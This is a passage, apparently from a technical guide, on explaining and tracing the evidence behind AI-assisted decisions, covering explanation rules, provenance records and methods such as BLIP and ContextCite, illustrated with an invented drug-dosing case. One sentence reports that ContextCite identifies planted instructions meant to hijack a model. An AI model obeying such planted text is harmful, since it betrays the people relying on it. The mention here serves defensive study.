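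The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles in most cases. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's proposal for the delay kept the August 2026 date for Article 86, which is in another chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

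### Why credit notices give only a few reasons

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

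The regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but according to its official commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Few regulators have put a number on how much explanation a person can use. This number is a judgment about letters to borrowers, offered without experimental evidence, so a builder has no reason to apply it to explanations for physicians or auditors.

To pick the reasons, a lender with a scoring system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The commentary accepts either the average of applicants who only just passed or the average of all applicants. In the following invented example, an applicant needs 285 points and has 205:

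| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 40 | 70 | 85 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 55 | 100 | 90 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 30 | 42 | 45 |
| Income | 80 | 78 | 90 |

She loses the most points on her use of her credit limit when compared with applicants who just passed, and on the length of her credit history when compared with all applicants. The gap is 45 points in each case. Both comparisons are legitimate, but if the lender gave only one reason, the reason in her letter would depend on which comparison it chose.

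She might not learn from the letter what to do next either. Suppose it lists the two largest shortfalls under the first method, and she improves both factors until she matches the applicants who just passed. She gains 75 points and reaches 280, still five points short of approval. The letter was accurate because it named the factors that counted most against her, but the lender did not have to tell her what would have changed the result. The commentary does not even require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her. The kind of explanation the EU Court suggested would have to address the five-point gap.

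Regulation B is stricter on accuracy. The reasons a lender gives must relate to factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A lender would break the rule by giving a reason that played no part in the decision, even if that reason would have justified a refusal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees these notices, applied the rule to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 states that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. It also warns that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. Many lenders use the sample form as a checklist, but Circular 2023-03 states that they cannot just tick the nearest box if the true reason is not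 listed. A lender that cuts someone's credit because of what she buys would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the kind of shop or goods.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, but not these two. Even if the bureau withdrew them, lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the statute and Regulation B require it.

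### How intelligence analysts describe their sources

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The judgment rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story turned out to be false. The policymakers who read it could not see how much depended on him. A 2004 reform law required standards for intelligence analysis, and two 2015 directives from the Director of National Intelligence now set them out.

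Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. They must also explain how uncertain their judgments are and why. The directive assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (55% to 80%) and "very likely" (80% to 95%). It forbids analysts to state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers may confuse how probable an event is with how good the evidence for that estimate is.

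Under ICD 206, the directive on sourcing, analysts cite their sources in endnotes. In the text, they add source descriptors, which are short remarks on anything that might affect a source's credibility, such as whether an informant had direct access to what he reported. They can also write a source summary statement, which assesses the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and identifies which sources matter most to the main judgments.

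A summary like this would have helped readers of the Iraq estimate more than any number of separate citations, because several reports from the same man can look like independent evidence. For the dosing software, the summary could be one line: "This dose depends mainly on one creatinine value, measured a year ago."

Policymakers usually cannot interview the informant or inspect the satellite image, so they depend on the analyst's description, whereas a physician can often open the laboratory report. The intelligence directives are therefore a better template for conclusions whose sources the reader cannot reach or has no time to read. They also depend on the writer knowing which sources shaped the judgment. That is reasonable to assume of an honest analyst, but a language model may attach a citation after settling on its answer, so its source summary needs a record, kept by other software,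 of what the model received.

### What the rules share and where they conflict

| Rule | Who informs whom | What it covers | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, Criterion 4 | Developer informs health professional | The software and the patient's case | The most decision-relevant information first, further detail as appropriate |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Developer of record software informs its users | The predictive tool | 31 attributes |
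| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Company informs the person affected | How it used her data to reach the result | A concise explanation, without every step |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | The system | Concise but complete instructions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer informs the person affected | The decision | The system's role and the main elements |
| Regulation B | Lender informs applicant | The refusal | The principal reasons, seldom more than four |
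| ICD 203 and 206 | Analyst informs policymaker | The judgment and its sources | Sources described in the text and cited in endnotes |

None of these rules requires a reasoning trace or treats a complete log as an explanation. Whoever gives the information has to select it and put it in terms the intended reader can understand. The rules that allow long lists, HTI-1 and Article 13, are for organizations that can study a system before using it. The rules require much less information for a person dealing with a single decision, but that information must be about her own case.

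Regulation B and the EU Court both require an explanation to state what actually produced the result, so a persuasive justification that the system did not use would be unlawful even if it were true. Criterion 4 instead requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation and reach her own judgment. Under the guidance, the software should also identify the inputs it used, but the main test is close to Fok and Weld's view that an explanation should let the reader verify the conclusion. A physician can verify a dose from the patient's data and the label without knowing how the software produced it, but a refused borrower wants to challenge the lender's own process, which she cannot verify from a reason made up afterwards.

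The rules also differ on whether uncertainty must be disclosed. An intelligence analyst must explain uncertainty and consider alternatives, and the FDA wants the output to identify missing data and other unknowns. A lender can refuse a loan without telling the applicant that she was five points short or that the score is often wrong for people like her. Article 86 does not expressly require a deployer to disclose such uncertainty either, although a court might find that an explanation without it is not meaningful. This information would be as useful to borrowers as it is to physicians, because it would help borrowers judge whether a refusal is worth challenging.

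The rules also treat secrecy differently. The FDA expects developers to describe the basis of a recommendation even if the software is proprietary, but a developer who prefers to keep it secret can instead have the software regulated as a medical device. A company like the one in CK doesn't have that option and must let an authority or a court decide what it has to disclose. Regulation B mostly avoids the problem, because a lender can name the factors that counted against someone without revealing how many points each was worth.

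A builder whose product falls under several of these rules will probably need several displays. A lender working in both the United States and the EU might give an American applicant two principal reasons and tell a European applicant which changes in her data would have led to approval. It can write both explanations accurately from the same record, provided the record shows, along with the final score, which data the system used, their values and how each affected the score.

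## Recording where the data came from and what was done to it

Suppose that in December the software recommends 20 mg for the man on rivaroxaban, and in June he has a serious bleed. By then his file has newer creatinine values, the laboratory may have corrected an old one, and the vendor has probably switched to another language model. Running the software again would only show what it recommends in June, so the hospital needs a record made in December to find out which creatinine value led to the 20 mg.

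Much of this information is hard or impossible to recover later. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, note that data sources change over time and that earlier versions may become inaccessible. The text sent to the model, the passages it received and the code it wrote may all disappear when a session ends unless software saves them. Inferring a source from the output afterwards is a poor substitute. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, compare such inference with methods that embed markers in data or models beforehand. The markers can identify a source explicitly, while inference gives only probabilities. Saving the identifier of a laboratory result when the software reads it also identifies the source explicitly, and it adds almost no overhead.

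### Entities, activities and agents

PROV, the standard that Moreau and Missier edited, describes the past using three types of thing. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a laboratory result or a dose recommendation. An *activity*, such as a calculation, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organization or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened.

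W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. Using the provenance record, she traces the chart to the regional figures behind it, and those figures to a government dataset and a list of regions. She also learns that Derek compiled the figures and drew the chart for Chart Generators Inc. Betty still has to find any error herself, but she knows which data to examine and whom to ask.

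In PROV, each version of a web page is a separate entity linked to the page in general, so a record can show that someone quoted an article before its author changed it. The man's two creatinine results also need separate entries, because a link to "the patient's creatinine" would be consistent with either dose.

PROV is older than today's AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which software tools to run. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover them. It records each tool use and each model call as an activity. Each model call is linked to its prompt, its response and the model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Ordinary calculations go into the same record, so a reader can trace data into the model and out again.

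Souza and colleagues designed PROV-AGENT with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, software scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spoil many layers. Using PROV-AGENT's record, an engineer can trace a bad choice back to its prompt and sensor readings, or forward to the layers it affected. A hospital could use the same forward search to find every patient whose dose was based on results from a faulty laboratory machine. The researchers only demonstrated PROV-AGENT on a workflow that imitated the printer's, and did not measure whether it helped engineers find errors faster.

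### A record for one dose

An invented record for the correct recommendation of 15 mg might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Source identifier | Laboratory result CR-20418 |
| Version and value | Version 1, 1.6 mg/dL |
| Time of measurement | 3 December 2026, 08:10 |
| Time of retrieval | 3 December 2026, 14:32 |
| Query run | Newest final creatinine result for this patient |
| Other inputs | Age 78; weight 70 kg, measured 3 December 2026 |
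| Code run | Cockcroft-Gault function, version 2; result 37.7 mL/min |
| Source of the threshold | US label for Xarelto, revision of March 2026, dosing table |
| Model version | Language model 4.1, temperature 0; it called the function and worded the recommendation |
| Output | 15 mg once a day with the evening meal |

The record needs both the time the creatinine was measured and the time the software retrieved it. If the software had used last year's creatinine, the retrieval time would be the same, and displaying only that time would make the old value look current. The physician also needs the query to know whether the software looked for the newest result or simply took one it came across.

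In PROV's notation, the main links are:

```
used(calculation, creatinine_CR20418_v1)
wasGeneratedBy(clearance, calculation)
wasDerivedFrom(clearance, creatinine_CR20418_v1)
wasAssociatedWith(calculation, dosing_software, formula_v2)
wasDerivedFrom(dose, clearance)
wasDerivedFrom(dose, label_March_2026)
```

The first line records only that the calculation read the creatinine value. The third also records that the value affected the result, which PROV leaves to whoever makes the record to establish. That is easy here because ordinary code does the calculation and the formula takes the value as an input. It would be much harder if a language model had read the whole laboratory history and written a dose directly.

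Recording how each link came about also helps. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish links that the running software logs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent itself declares. They consider declared links the weakest. Citations written by the model are declared links, as are sources it mentions in its reasoning trace.

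### When the answer quotes a document

If the software quotes the drug label, the record should contain the label's identifier and revision, the position of the passage, the exact text that went to the model and the time of retrieval. A web address is not enough, since it may lead to a revised label next year. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does, so an auditor can use it to check whether she has the same document. The builder should also keep a copy where the license allows it, because a hash cannot restore a lost document.

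The software can compare the quotation with the saved passage, character by character, and log the result, so the reader does not have to rely on the model for the wording. The record should also include passages the model received but did not quote.

### When code computes the answer from tables

Suppose a pharmacist asks what share of the hospital's rivaroxaban patients received too high a dose last month, and the system answers 4%. The system calculated this figure, which appears in no document, by writing a program that selected the patients, compared their doses with their kidney function, and divided the number whose dose was too high by the total. The evidence for the answer is therefore the rows, filters and formula the program used.

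*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) summarizes the names database researchers use for these parts. *Why-provenance* is the set of input rows that produce a result, *where-provenance* is the table, row or column a value comes from, and *how-provenance* is the series of operations that turned the input into the result.

A filter can affect the result more than the formula does. Suppose the program found 12 overdoses among 300 patients but had left out another 100 who had no recent creatinine result. The true share among all 400 could be anywhere from 3%, if none of those 100 received too much, to 28%, if all of them did. The pharmacist would need to see how many patients each filter removed.

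An answer can depend on values that it doesn't mention. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table of renewable energy sources and a question about which is the most efficient among those that cost at most $50 per MWh and score at least 3 for scalability. The answer is wind power, at 30–45%. Wind's cost and scalability score are part of the evidence, although the answer mentions neither. A careful reader would also want the row for hydropower, which is 70–90% efficient but can cost up to $70 per MWh.

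Asking a model afterwards which cells support an answer works badly. When Anvekar and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few examples and asked it to do this for Wikipedia tables, only 14.5% of the cells it named were correct, and it found only 10.1% of the correct cells. Their own method, which breaks the question into smaller ones, reached 74.2% and 67.1%, but it still missed about a third of the correct cells and works only on single tables. A program that logs the rows passing each filter avoids most of this guesswork.

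The builder should therefore save the code and its output. In the system described in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026), one language model writes the analysis code, a separate process runs it, and all later statistical statements must rest on the saved output. If the code fails, another model revises it and the process runs it again. The record should include these repairs, because a repair can change the question being answered. For example, if a program crashes on missing creatinine values, a model can get it to run by skipping those patients, but the results then cover only patients with recorded values.

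*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of treating generated code as disposable, and proposes keeping the formula so that analysts can repeat the analysis on new data without asking the model again. An auditor would more often want to repeat it on the old data, so she would also need the tables as they were when the analysis was first run.

Few users will read the code, though. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) asked 18 data visualization practitioners how they checked a language model's work. Eight looked for visible errors, five spot-checked some values, three compared the result with the raw data, and two read through the code. Row counts and a few sample rows would suit these habits better than a saved program alone.

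### When the answer comes from training

A physician might ask a chatbot at what creatinine clearance the rivaroxaban dose changes, and the chatbot might answer "50 mL/min" without looking anything up. The software can log the question, the model version and the fact that the model consulted no document. It should show her that the model consulted no document, so that she knows to check the label herself. It can't log a source for the answer because a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) do not link back to the training data, as Hohensinner and colleagues explain.

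Researchers can search the training data of a few models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the open OLMo models that finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. The tool keeps roughly one stretch for every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer, preferring long stretches with unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance. Because the index is sorted in advance, searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds on average. If the model says that Seattle's Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open a web page with the same words and judge whether to believe it.

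A match does not show that the model learned the fact from that page. It may have learned the 50 mL/min threshold from thousands of pages that word it differently, and the matching page may have contributed almost nothing. The matching page could even be about another drug. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

Word-for-word matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. It explains that each new name interrupts the match, so a longer piece of code breaks into short fragments that occur in many documents, and the true source no longer ranks first.

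*Influence functions* address cause more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if the model had trained without a particular example. The exact test would be to retrain the model once for every example, which nobody can afford for a large model. The usual estimate for a training example z and an answer q is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L measures how that error would respond to a small change in each parameter. H describes how the average training error curves around the model's current parameters. A high score means leaving out z would probably have made the answer less likely.

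According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the formula for this estimate assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which is rarely the case for neural networks. For a language model, H is also far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters to passages in its 160 billion tokens of training text. To test whether a passage influenced an answer, they trained the model on that passage for one more step and measured how much more probable the answer became. Their method was the best at finding influential passages, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact in the answer. Many influential passages only made common names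 or a particular kind of answer more probable. The influential passages and those that stated the fact overlapped more as models and training data grew.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text without any sentence containing a certain fact or grammatical construction. This confirmed that the first model had learned the fact or construction from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. The sentences with high scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or construction. The models were small, so larger ones may give different results. Such tests also take a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its results by retraining.

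Different methods of tracing a model's output to its training data can point to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that suits their claim. A record of a trace should therefore name the method used and include the results of any others tried.

All of this requires the training data, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Hohensinner and colleagues note that the major developers keep their data secret, so a hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't do this tracing. For a drug dose, it is much easier to have the software retrieve and record the current label.

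### What a signature establishes

A record is of limited use in a dispute if its keeper can change it without anyone noticing. A vendor that fears a lawsuit could edit its log to replace last year's creatinine value with today's. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of logging and provenance systems and found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering.

Content Credentials are an existing way to sign such information. The standard, developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), lets the maker of a photograph, video or document attach a signed account of its origin and edits. If someone later alters the file or the account, the signature check fails. A valid credential therefore shows which certificate holder signed the account and that the signed material has not changed since.

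A valid signature does not establish that the account is complete or the content true. Software could sign a recommendation of 20 mg based on last year's creatinine, and the signature would still be valid. A missing credential proves little, because people can remove credentials, for instance by taking a screenshot.

A dosing log can use the same technique. If each signed entry includes a hash of the one before, nobody can delete an entry from the middle without breaking the chain. The vendor could still rebuild and re-sign the whole chain, so the hospital should regularly receive and keep a copy of the latest hash.

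### How records fail

Software often reads a copy of a database instead of the database itself. If the copy was made at midnight and the laboratory reports the creatinine of 1.6 the next morning, a query for the newest result that afternoon will return last year's 1.0, because that is the newest result in the copy. The time of retrieval alone would make the 1.0 look current, so the record also needs the time of the copy. The display could then show the physician that it covers laboratory data only up to midnight.

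A source can also change while keeping the same identifier. Suppose the laboratory later corrects today's creatinine from 1.6 to 1.1 and overwrites the old value. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets a clearance of 54.8 mL/min and a dose of 20 mg, and may conclude that the software was wrong to recommend 15 mg. To see that the laboratory made the mistake, she would need a saved copy of the original value or an earlier version of the laboratory result.

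Sometimes the records exist but nothing connects them. Souza and colleagues observe that logs of prompts and responses are typically isolated from the rest of a workflow. The vendor's log might contain a prompt with "creatinine 1.6" while the laboratory's database contains several results of 1.6 for the same man. If the software passes the result's identifier along with its value, the auditor can tell which result it used.

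Other records contain data that the reader isn't allowed to see. A physician can open her patient's laboratory report, but an outside auditor may have no right to. Moreau and Missier describe a record of W3C's publishing process that lists restricted documents by identifier only, so an auditor knows that they exist and can ask for access. Replacing a creatinine value with its hash would not protect it, because there are only a few hundred plausible values and anyone could hash them all and compare. A better option is to adapt the approach of *Metadata-Driven AI*, in which the model writes a formula without seeing the data and the code runs where the data are stored. An auditor could send the hospital a query to check whether a newer creatinine result existed at the time, and receive only a yes or no.

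Even a complete, signed and well-connected log may not show which evidence supports which claim. If the log records only that the software opened both creatinine results and ran a calculation, it is consistent with either dose.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that turns an agent's log into a graph linking each claim to its evidence. In one example, an agent analyzed hourly air-quality readings and reported the typical daily pattern. A reviewer could start from that finding, open the plot and tables behind it, and trace them back to the script, including a failed first run and its repair. The graph's lowest layer is a faithful copy of the session, but a language model groups related records and links evidence to claims. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model can make mistakes, so they keep the original records visible beside the graph. They also recommend replacing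 the model's inferred links with links that software logs directly where possible. For example, the dosing software can log a link when it passes a creatinine value to the formula.

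## Finding the smallest evidence that reproduces an answer

A log may record that a model received a 35-page police file and answered with an officer's name. Anyone who wants to check the name still has to read all 35 pages, unless software can cut the file down to the sentences the answer depends on. Database researchers precisely defined "depends on" long before language models could answer such questions.

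### Witnesses in a database

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses the example of a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. BayTours has two boat tours, to Santa Cruz and Monterey, and the row for either one, together with BayTours' row in the agency table, is enough to put it in the result.

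A *witness* is any set of rows that is enough to put BayTours in the result. The agency row and the Santa Cruz tour form a witness, and so do the agency row and the Monterey tour. Adding rows to a witness gives another witness, up to the whole database, so there can be very many, most containing irrelevant rows. A *minimal witness* contains no smaller witness. BayTours has two minimal witnesses, which are the two pairs above.

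An earlier method, called lineage, merges the witnesses into a single list of three rows, so a reader cannot tell that BayTours would stay in the result if it cancelled one of the tours. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) proposed *why-provenance*, which keeps the witnesses separate. Writing the same query differently may change the list of witnesses, but it does not change the minimal witnesses.

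A database can compute witnesses from the query because every step follows a known rule. Nobody has such rules for a language model, so researchers change the model's input text and check whether the answer changes.

### Minimal evidence for a model's answer

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran adapt minimal witnesses to language models. Let T be a text made up of sentences, Q a question, and A = L(T, Q) model L's answer. Let P be a selection of sentences from T in their original order, and let ≡ mean that two answers are equivalent, as "2012" and "year 2012" are.

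- P is *verifiable* provenance if L(P, Q) ≡ A. The same model gives an equivalent answer from the selection alone.
- P is *minimal* if, in addition, L(P \ s, Q) ≢ A for every sentence s in P. Deleting any one sentence changes the answer.
- P is *strictly minimal* if, in addition, L(P′, Q) ≢ A for every smaller selection P′ within P. Deleting several sentences at once doesn't preserve the answer either.

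Suppose the file of the man on rivaroxaban consists of six sentences:

1. He is 78, weighs 70 kg and has atrial fibrillation.
2. In December 2025, his creatinine clearance was 60 mL/min.
3. He has no known allergies.
4. The label recommends 20 mg of rivaroxaban a day for a clearance above 50 mL/min, and 15 mg otherwise.
5. In December 2025, his cardiologist recommended 20 mg a day.
6. In December 2026, his creatinine clearance was 38 mL/min.

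The correct dose is 15 mg, but the model answers 20 mg. Suppose it does so whenever it receives sentence 5, or sentences 2 and 4 together, regardless of what else it receives. Software can then look for a minimal selection by deleting one sentence at a time, starting from the end:

| Sentence deleted | Sentences left | Model's answer | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20 mg | Leaves it out |
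| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 mg | Leaves it out |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | No dose | Puts it back |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 20 mg | Leaves it out |
| 2 | 1, 4 | No dose | Puts it back |
| 1 | 2, 4 | 20 mg | Leaves it out |

The result is sentences 2 and 4. If the software starts from the beginning of the file instead, it keeps only sentence 5. Both selections are strictly minimal and they share no sentences, so the order of deletion determines which one the physician sees.

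A minimal selection is therefore not always the shortest, and a longer one can be more useful. Sentence 5 only repeats someone else's recommendation, whereas sentences 2 and 4 give the physician a measurement, its date and a threshold, all of which she can check.

### How BLIP cuts the cost

The software could guarantee finding the shortest selection by trying every possible one. Each sentence is either in or out, so a text of n sentences has 2ⁿ selections. That is 64 for the six-sentence file and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a 300-sentence document.

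Deleting one sentence at a time takes far fewer attempts, but each attempt requires another model call, and the early calls include almost the whole document. When Lin and colleagues tried this on scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens, it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question.

The BLIP system first discards most of the text in large pieces. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model gives the original answer again, which usually takes no more than three blocks. If about eight blocks are not enough, BLIP switches to a binary search, testing the midpoint of the remaining range and discarding half of it each time.

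In the second phase, BLIP deletes sentences from the remaining text, working backwards as in the table. This keeps the beginning of the text the same between calls, and model providers charge less for text they have just processed. If more than about ten sentences remain, BLIP deletes them in batches of one, two, four and so on, returning to single sentences whenever the answer changes. It repeats the process until a complete pass removes nothing, which guarantees that the selection is minimal.

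The method works best on *strongly monotonic* tasks, where adding more of the document to a sufficient selection never changes the answer. The binary search can then safely discard half the range. A sentence that the software had to put back can never be removed later, so one pass is enough, and a minimal selection is also strictly minimal. Lin and colleagues tested this property by adding random sentences from the document to minimal selections. The answer stayed the same in 88% to 94% of cases on average, depending on the model.

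They also claim that a weaker condition makes every minimal selection strictly minimal, but there is a counterexample. The condition is that any sufficient selection can be built back up to the full text by adding one sentence at a time, in some order, without losing the answer. Suppose a text has four sentences and the answer returns only for the selections {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. The condition holds, yet deletion from the end stops at {1, 2, 3}, even though sentence 1 alone is enough. If this matters, a builder can test every subset of the final selection, since five sentences have only 32 subsets.

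### What BLIP's tests found

Lin and colleagues developed BLIP while working with journalists and lawyers on a database of police use of force, which covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. The journalists need the names of the officers who used force, and they often read each document to check a model's answer. A keyword search made this checking seven times faster but missed relevant passages and returned irrelevant ones. With BLIP, a journalist can start from the short passage that led the model to the name.

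Simpler ways of choosing the passage often fail. The researchers took 500 question-document pairs from each of five collections, including scientific papers, legal contracts and medical abstracts. They asked GPT-4o to answer from only the 10% of each text most similar to the question, and it gave its original answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the collection. They also asked three models to name the sentences behind an answer, and those sentences reproduced it in 53%, 65% and 74% of cases on average. These models are now old and newer ones may do better, but a builder can test each selection with one more model call instead of trusting the model to choose well.

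BLIP's selections reproduced the answer every time because it accepts only selections that do. With the recommended settings, the selections contained about 3% to 11% of the text, and finding one cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question.

A harder test used questions about tables for which the correct rows were known. BLIP's selections always included those rows and matched them exactly in at least 96% of cases. When GPT-4o was asked to name the rows itself, it matched them exactly in 62% to 79% of cases.

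Eight people also judged the evidence for answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. On average, they rated the usefulness of BLIP's selections 4.75 out of 5, and that of retrieved passages 3.1. They thought BLIP showed the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for retrieval. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and measured what people found useful, which may differ from what helps them catch a wrong answer.

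### Scoring every sentence instead

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also deletes text, but it scores each sentence instead of selecting a set. The paper calls this *contributive* attribution because it aims at faithfulness, which means identifying the sentences that influenced the answer, whether or not they support it. A sentence that the model misread should therefore score highly if it influenced the answer.

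ContextCite deletes a random half or so of the sentences, measures how probable the original answer still is, and repeats this 32 times. It then fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was deleted. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica, where the answer depended mainly on two sentences.

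ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the calls can run in parallel and their results can be reused for every statement in the answer. It also needs the model's probabilities, which BLIP's basic test does not. But it can score how much each source sentence influenced a single statement in a long answer. In tests with planted instructions meant to hijack the model, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

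Many other methods estimate the effect of deleting each sentence alone. They would give every sentence in the six-sentence file a score of zero, because the model can reach the same answer from sentence 5 or from sentences 2 and 4 together, and deleting any one sentence leaves at least one of these sets intact.

Random deletion partly solves this, because it sometimes removes sentence 5 along with 2 or 4. In a simplified version that records only whether the model answers 20 mg, sentence 5 would score 0.75 after enough rounds, sentences 2 and 4 would score 0.25 each, and the rest would score zero. But a reader can't tell from these scores that sentence 2 is useless without sentence 4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect trouble when several sources contain the same information, and suggest testing the fitted formula on deletions that weren't used to fit it.

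*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the effects of single deletions with much less computation. The number of model calls depends on the accuracy required, not the length of the text, if the model meets a mathematical stability condition. This helps with long documents, but in the six-sentence file, the estimated effect of deleting any one sentence would still be zero.

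When evidence is repeated, finding a sufficient set of sentences works better than hiding one sentence at a time. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) trained small models to look up facts in artificial records, so the correct evidence was known in advance. When a record had several copies, hiding one copy no longer made a difference, but models from separate training runs still largely agreed on which records were sufficient.

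Allchin also tested *attention*, the internal weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. In one task, the text gave several values for the same item and only the last was correct, much like the man's creatinine clearance. The models usually answered correctly, but in every example their attention also covered at least one outdated value. A display that used attention to choose which text to highlight could therefore mark last year's result even when the model had used today's.

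### When the evidence satisfies only the model

A selection that is enough for a model may not be enough for a person. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), researchers removed words from a model's input for as long as its prediction stayed the same, and most of what remained was nonsense to people. BLIP keeps whole sentences, which helps, but one of its selections read "Involved officer: reporting officer – John Smith" (not his real name). The model could name the officer from this, but people in the study could not tell whether he had used force.

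Facts that the model already knows are a more common problem. Many models probably learned in training that the rivaroxaban dose changes at 50 mL/min. Such a model could work out the 20 mg dose from a clearance of 60 without sentence 4, so deletion might leave only sentence 2. A physician who doesn't remember the threshold would then be missing half of the evidence. A model that knows the whole answer would reproduce it even if every sentence were deleted.

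Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on cybersecurity texts and compared attribution scores before and after. ContextCite and three other methods ranked the same passages differently once the models had learned some of the contents. The researchers also adapted the methods to distinguish passages the models had learned from new ones, but the best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%.

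A model may have used a passage even if the passage gets a low score. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the text provided. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the text. A model may thus use the threshold in sentence 4, yet give the same answer from memory when someone deletes it.

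A builder can detect part of this problem by asking the model the question once without any text. If the answer is the same, the software should look for passages that support it, whether or not the model needed them.

### Wrong answers and contrary evidence

Sentences 2 and 4 reproduce the 20 mg answer, but the man should get 15 mg. The test shows only that the same model gives the same answer, so it repeats the model's mistakes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot provide a correct justification for a wrong answer. It can still help expose a wrong answer, because the physician would see that the clearance in sentence 2 was a year old and might look for a newer measurement.

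She would see no sign that the file already contained it. Sentence 6 was removed first because the model could answer 20 mg without it. Evidence against an answer will usually be removed for the same reason, so the display looks most convincing where the model has overlooked something.

Deletion could also help find the missing evidence. Suppose the software removes one sentence from each minimal selection, say 2 and 5, and asks the model again. With only sentences 1, 3, 4 and 6, the model would probably answer 15 mg. The software could then show sentence 6 as evidence for a different dose. This is similar to what Cheney and colleagues call the view deletion problem in databases, which is to find input rows whose removal makes a given row disappear from the result. A builder would have to test this on real files first, since a model may also change its answer just because it has lost useful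 context.

### Claims of absence and totals

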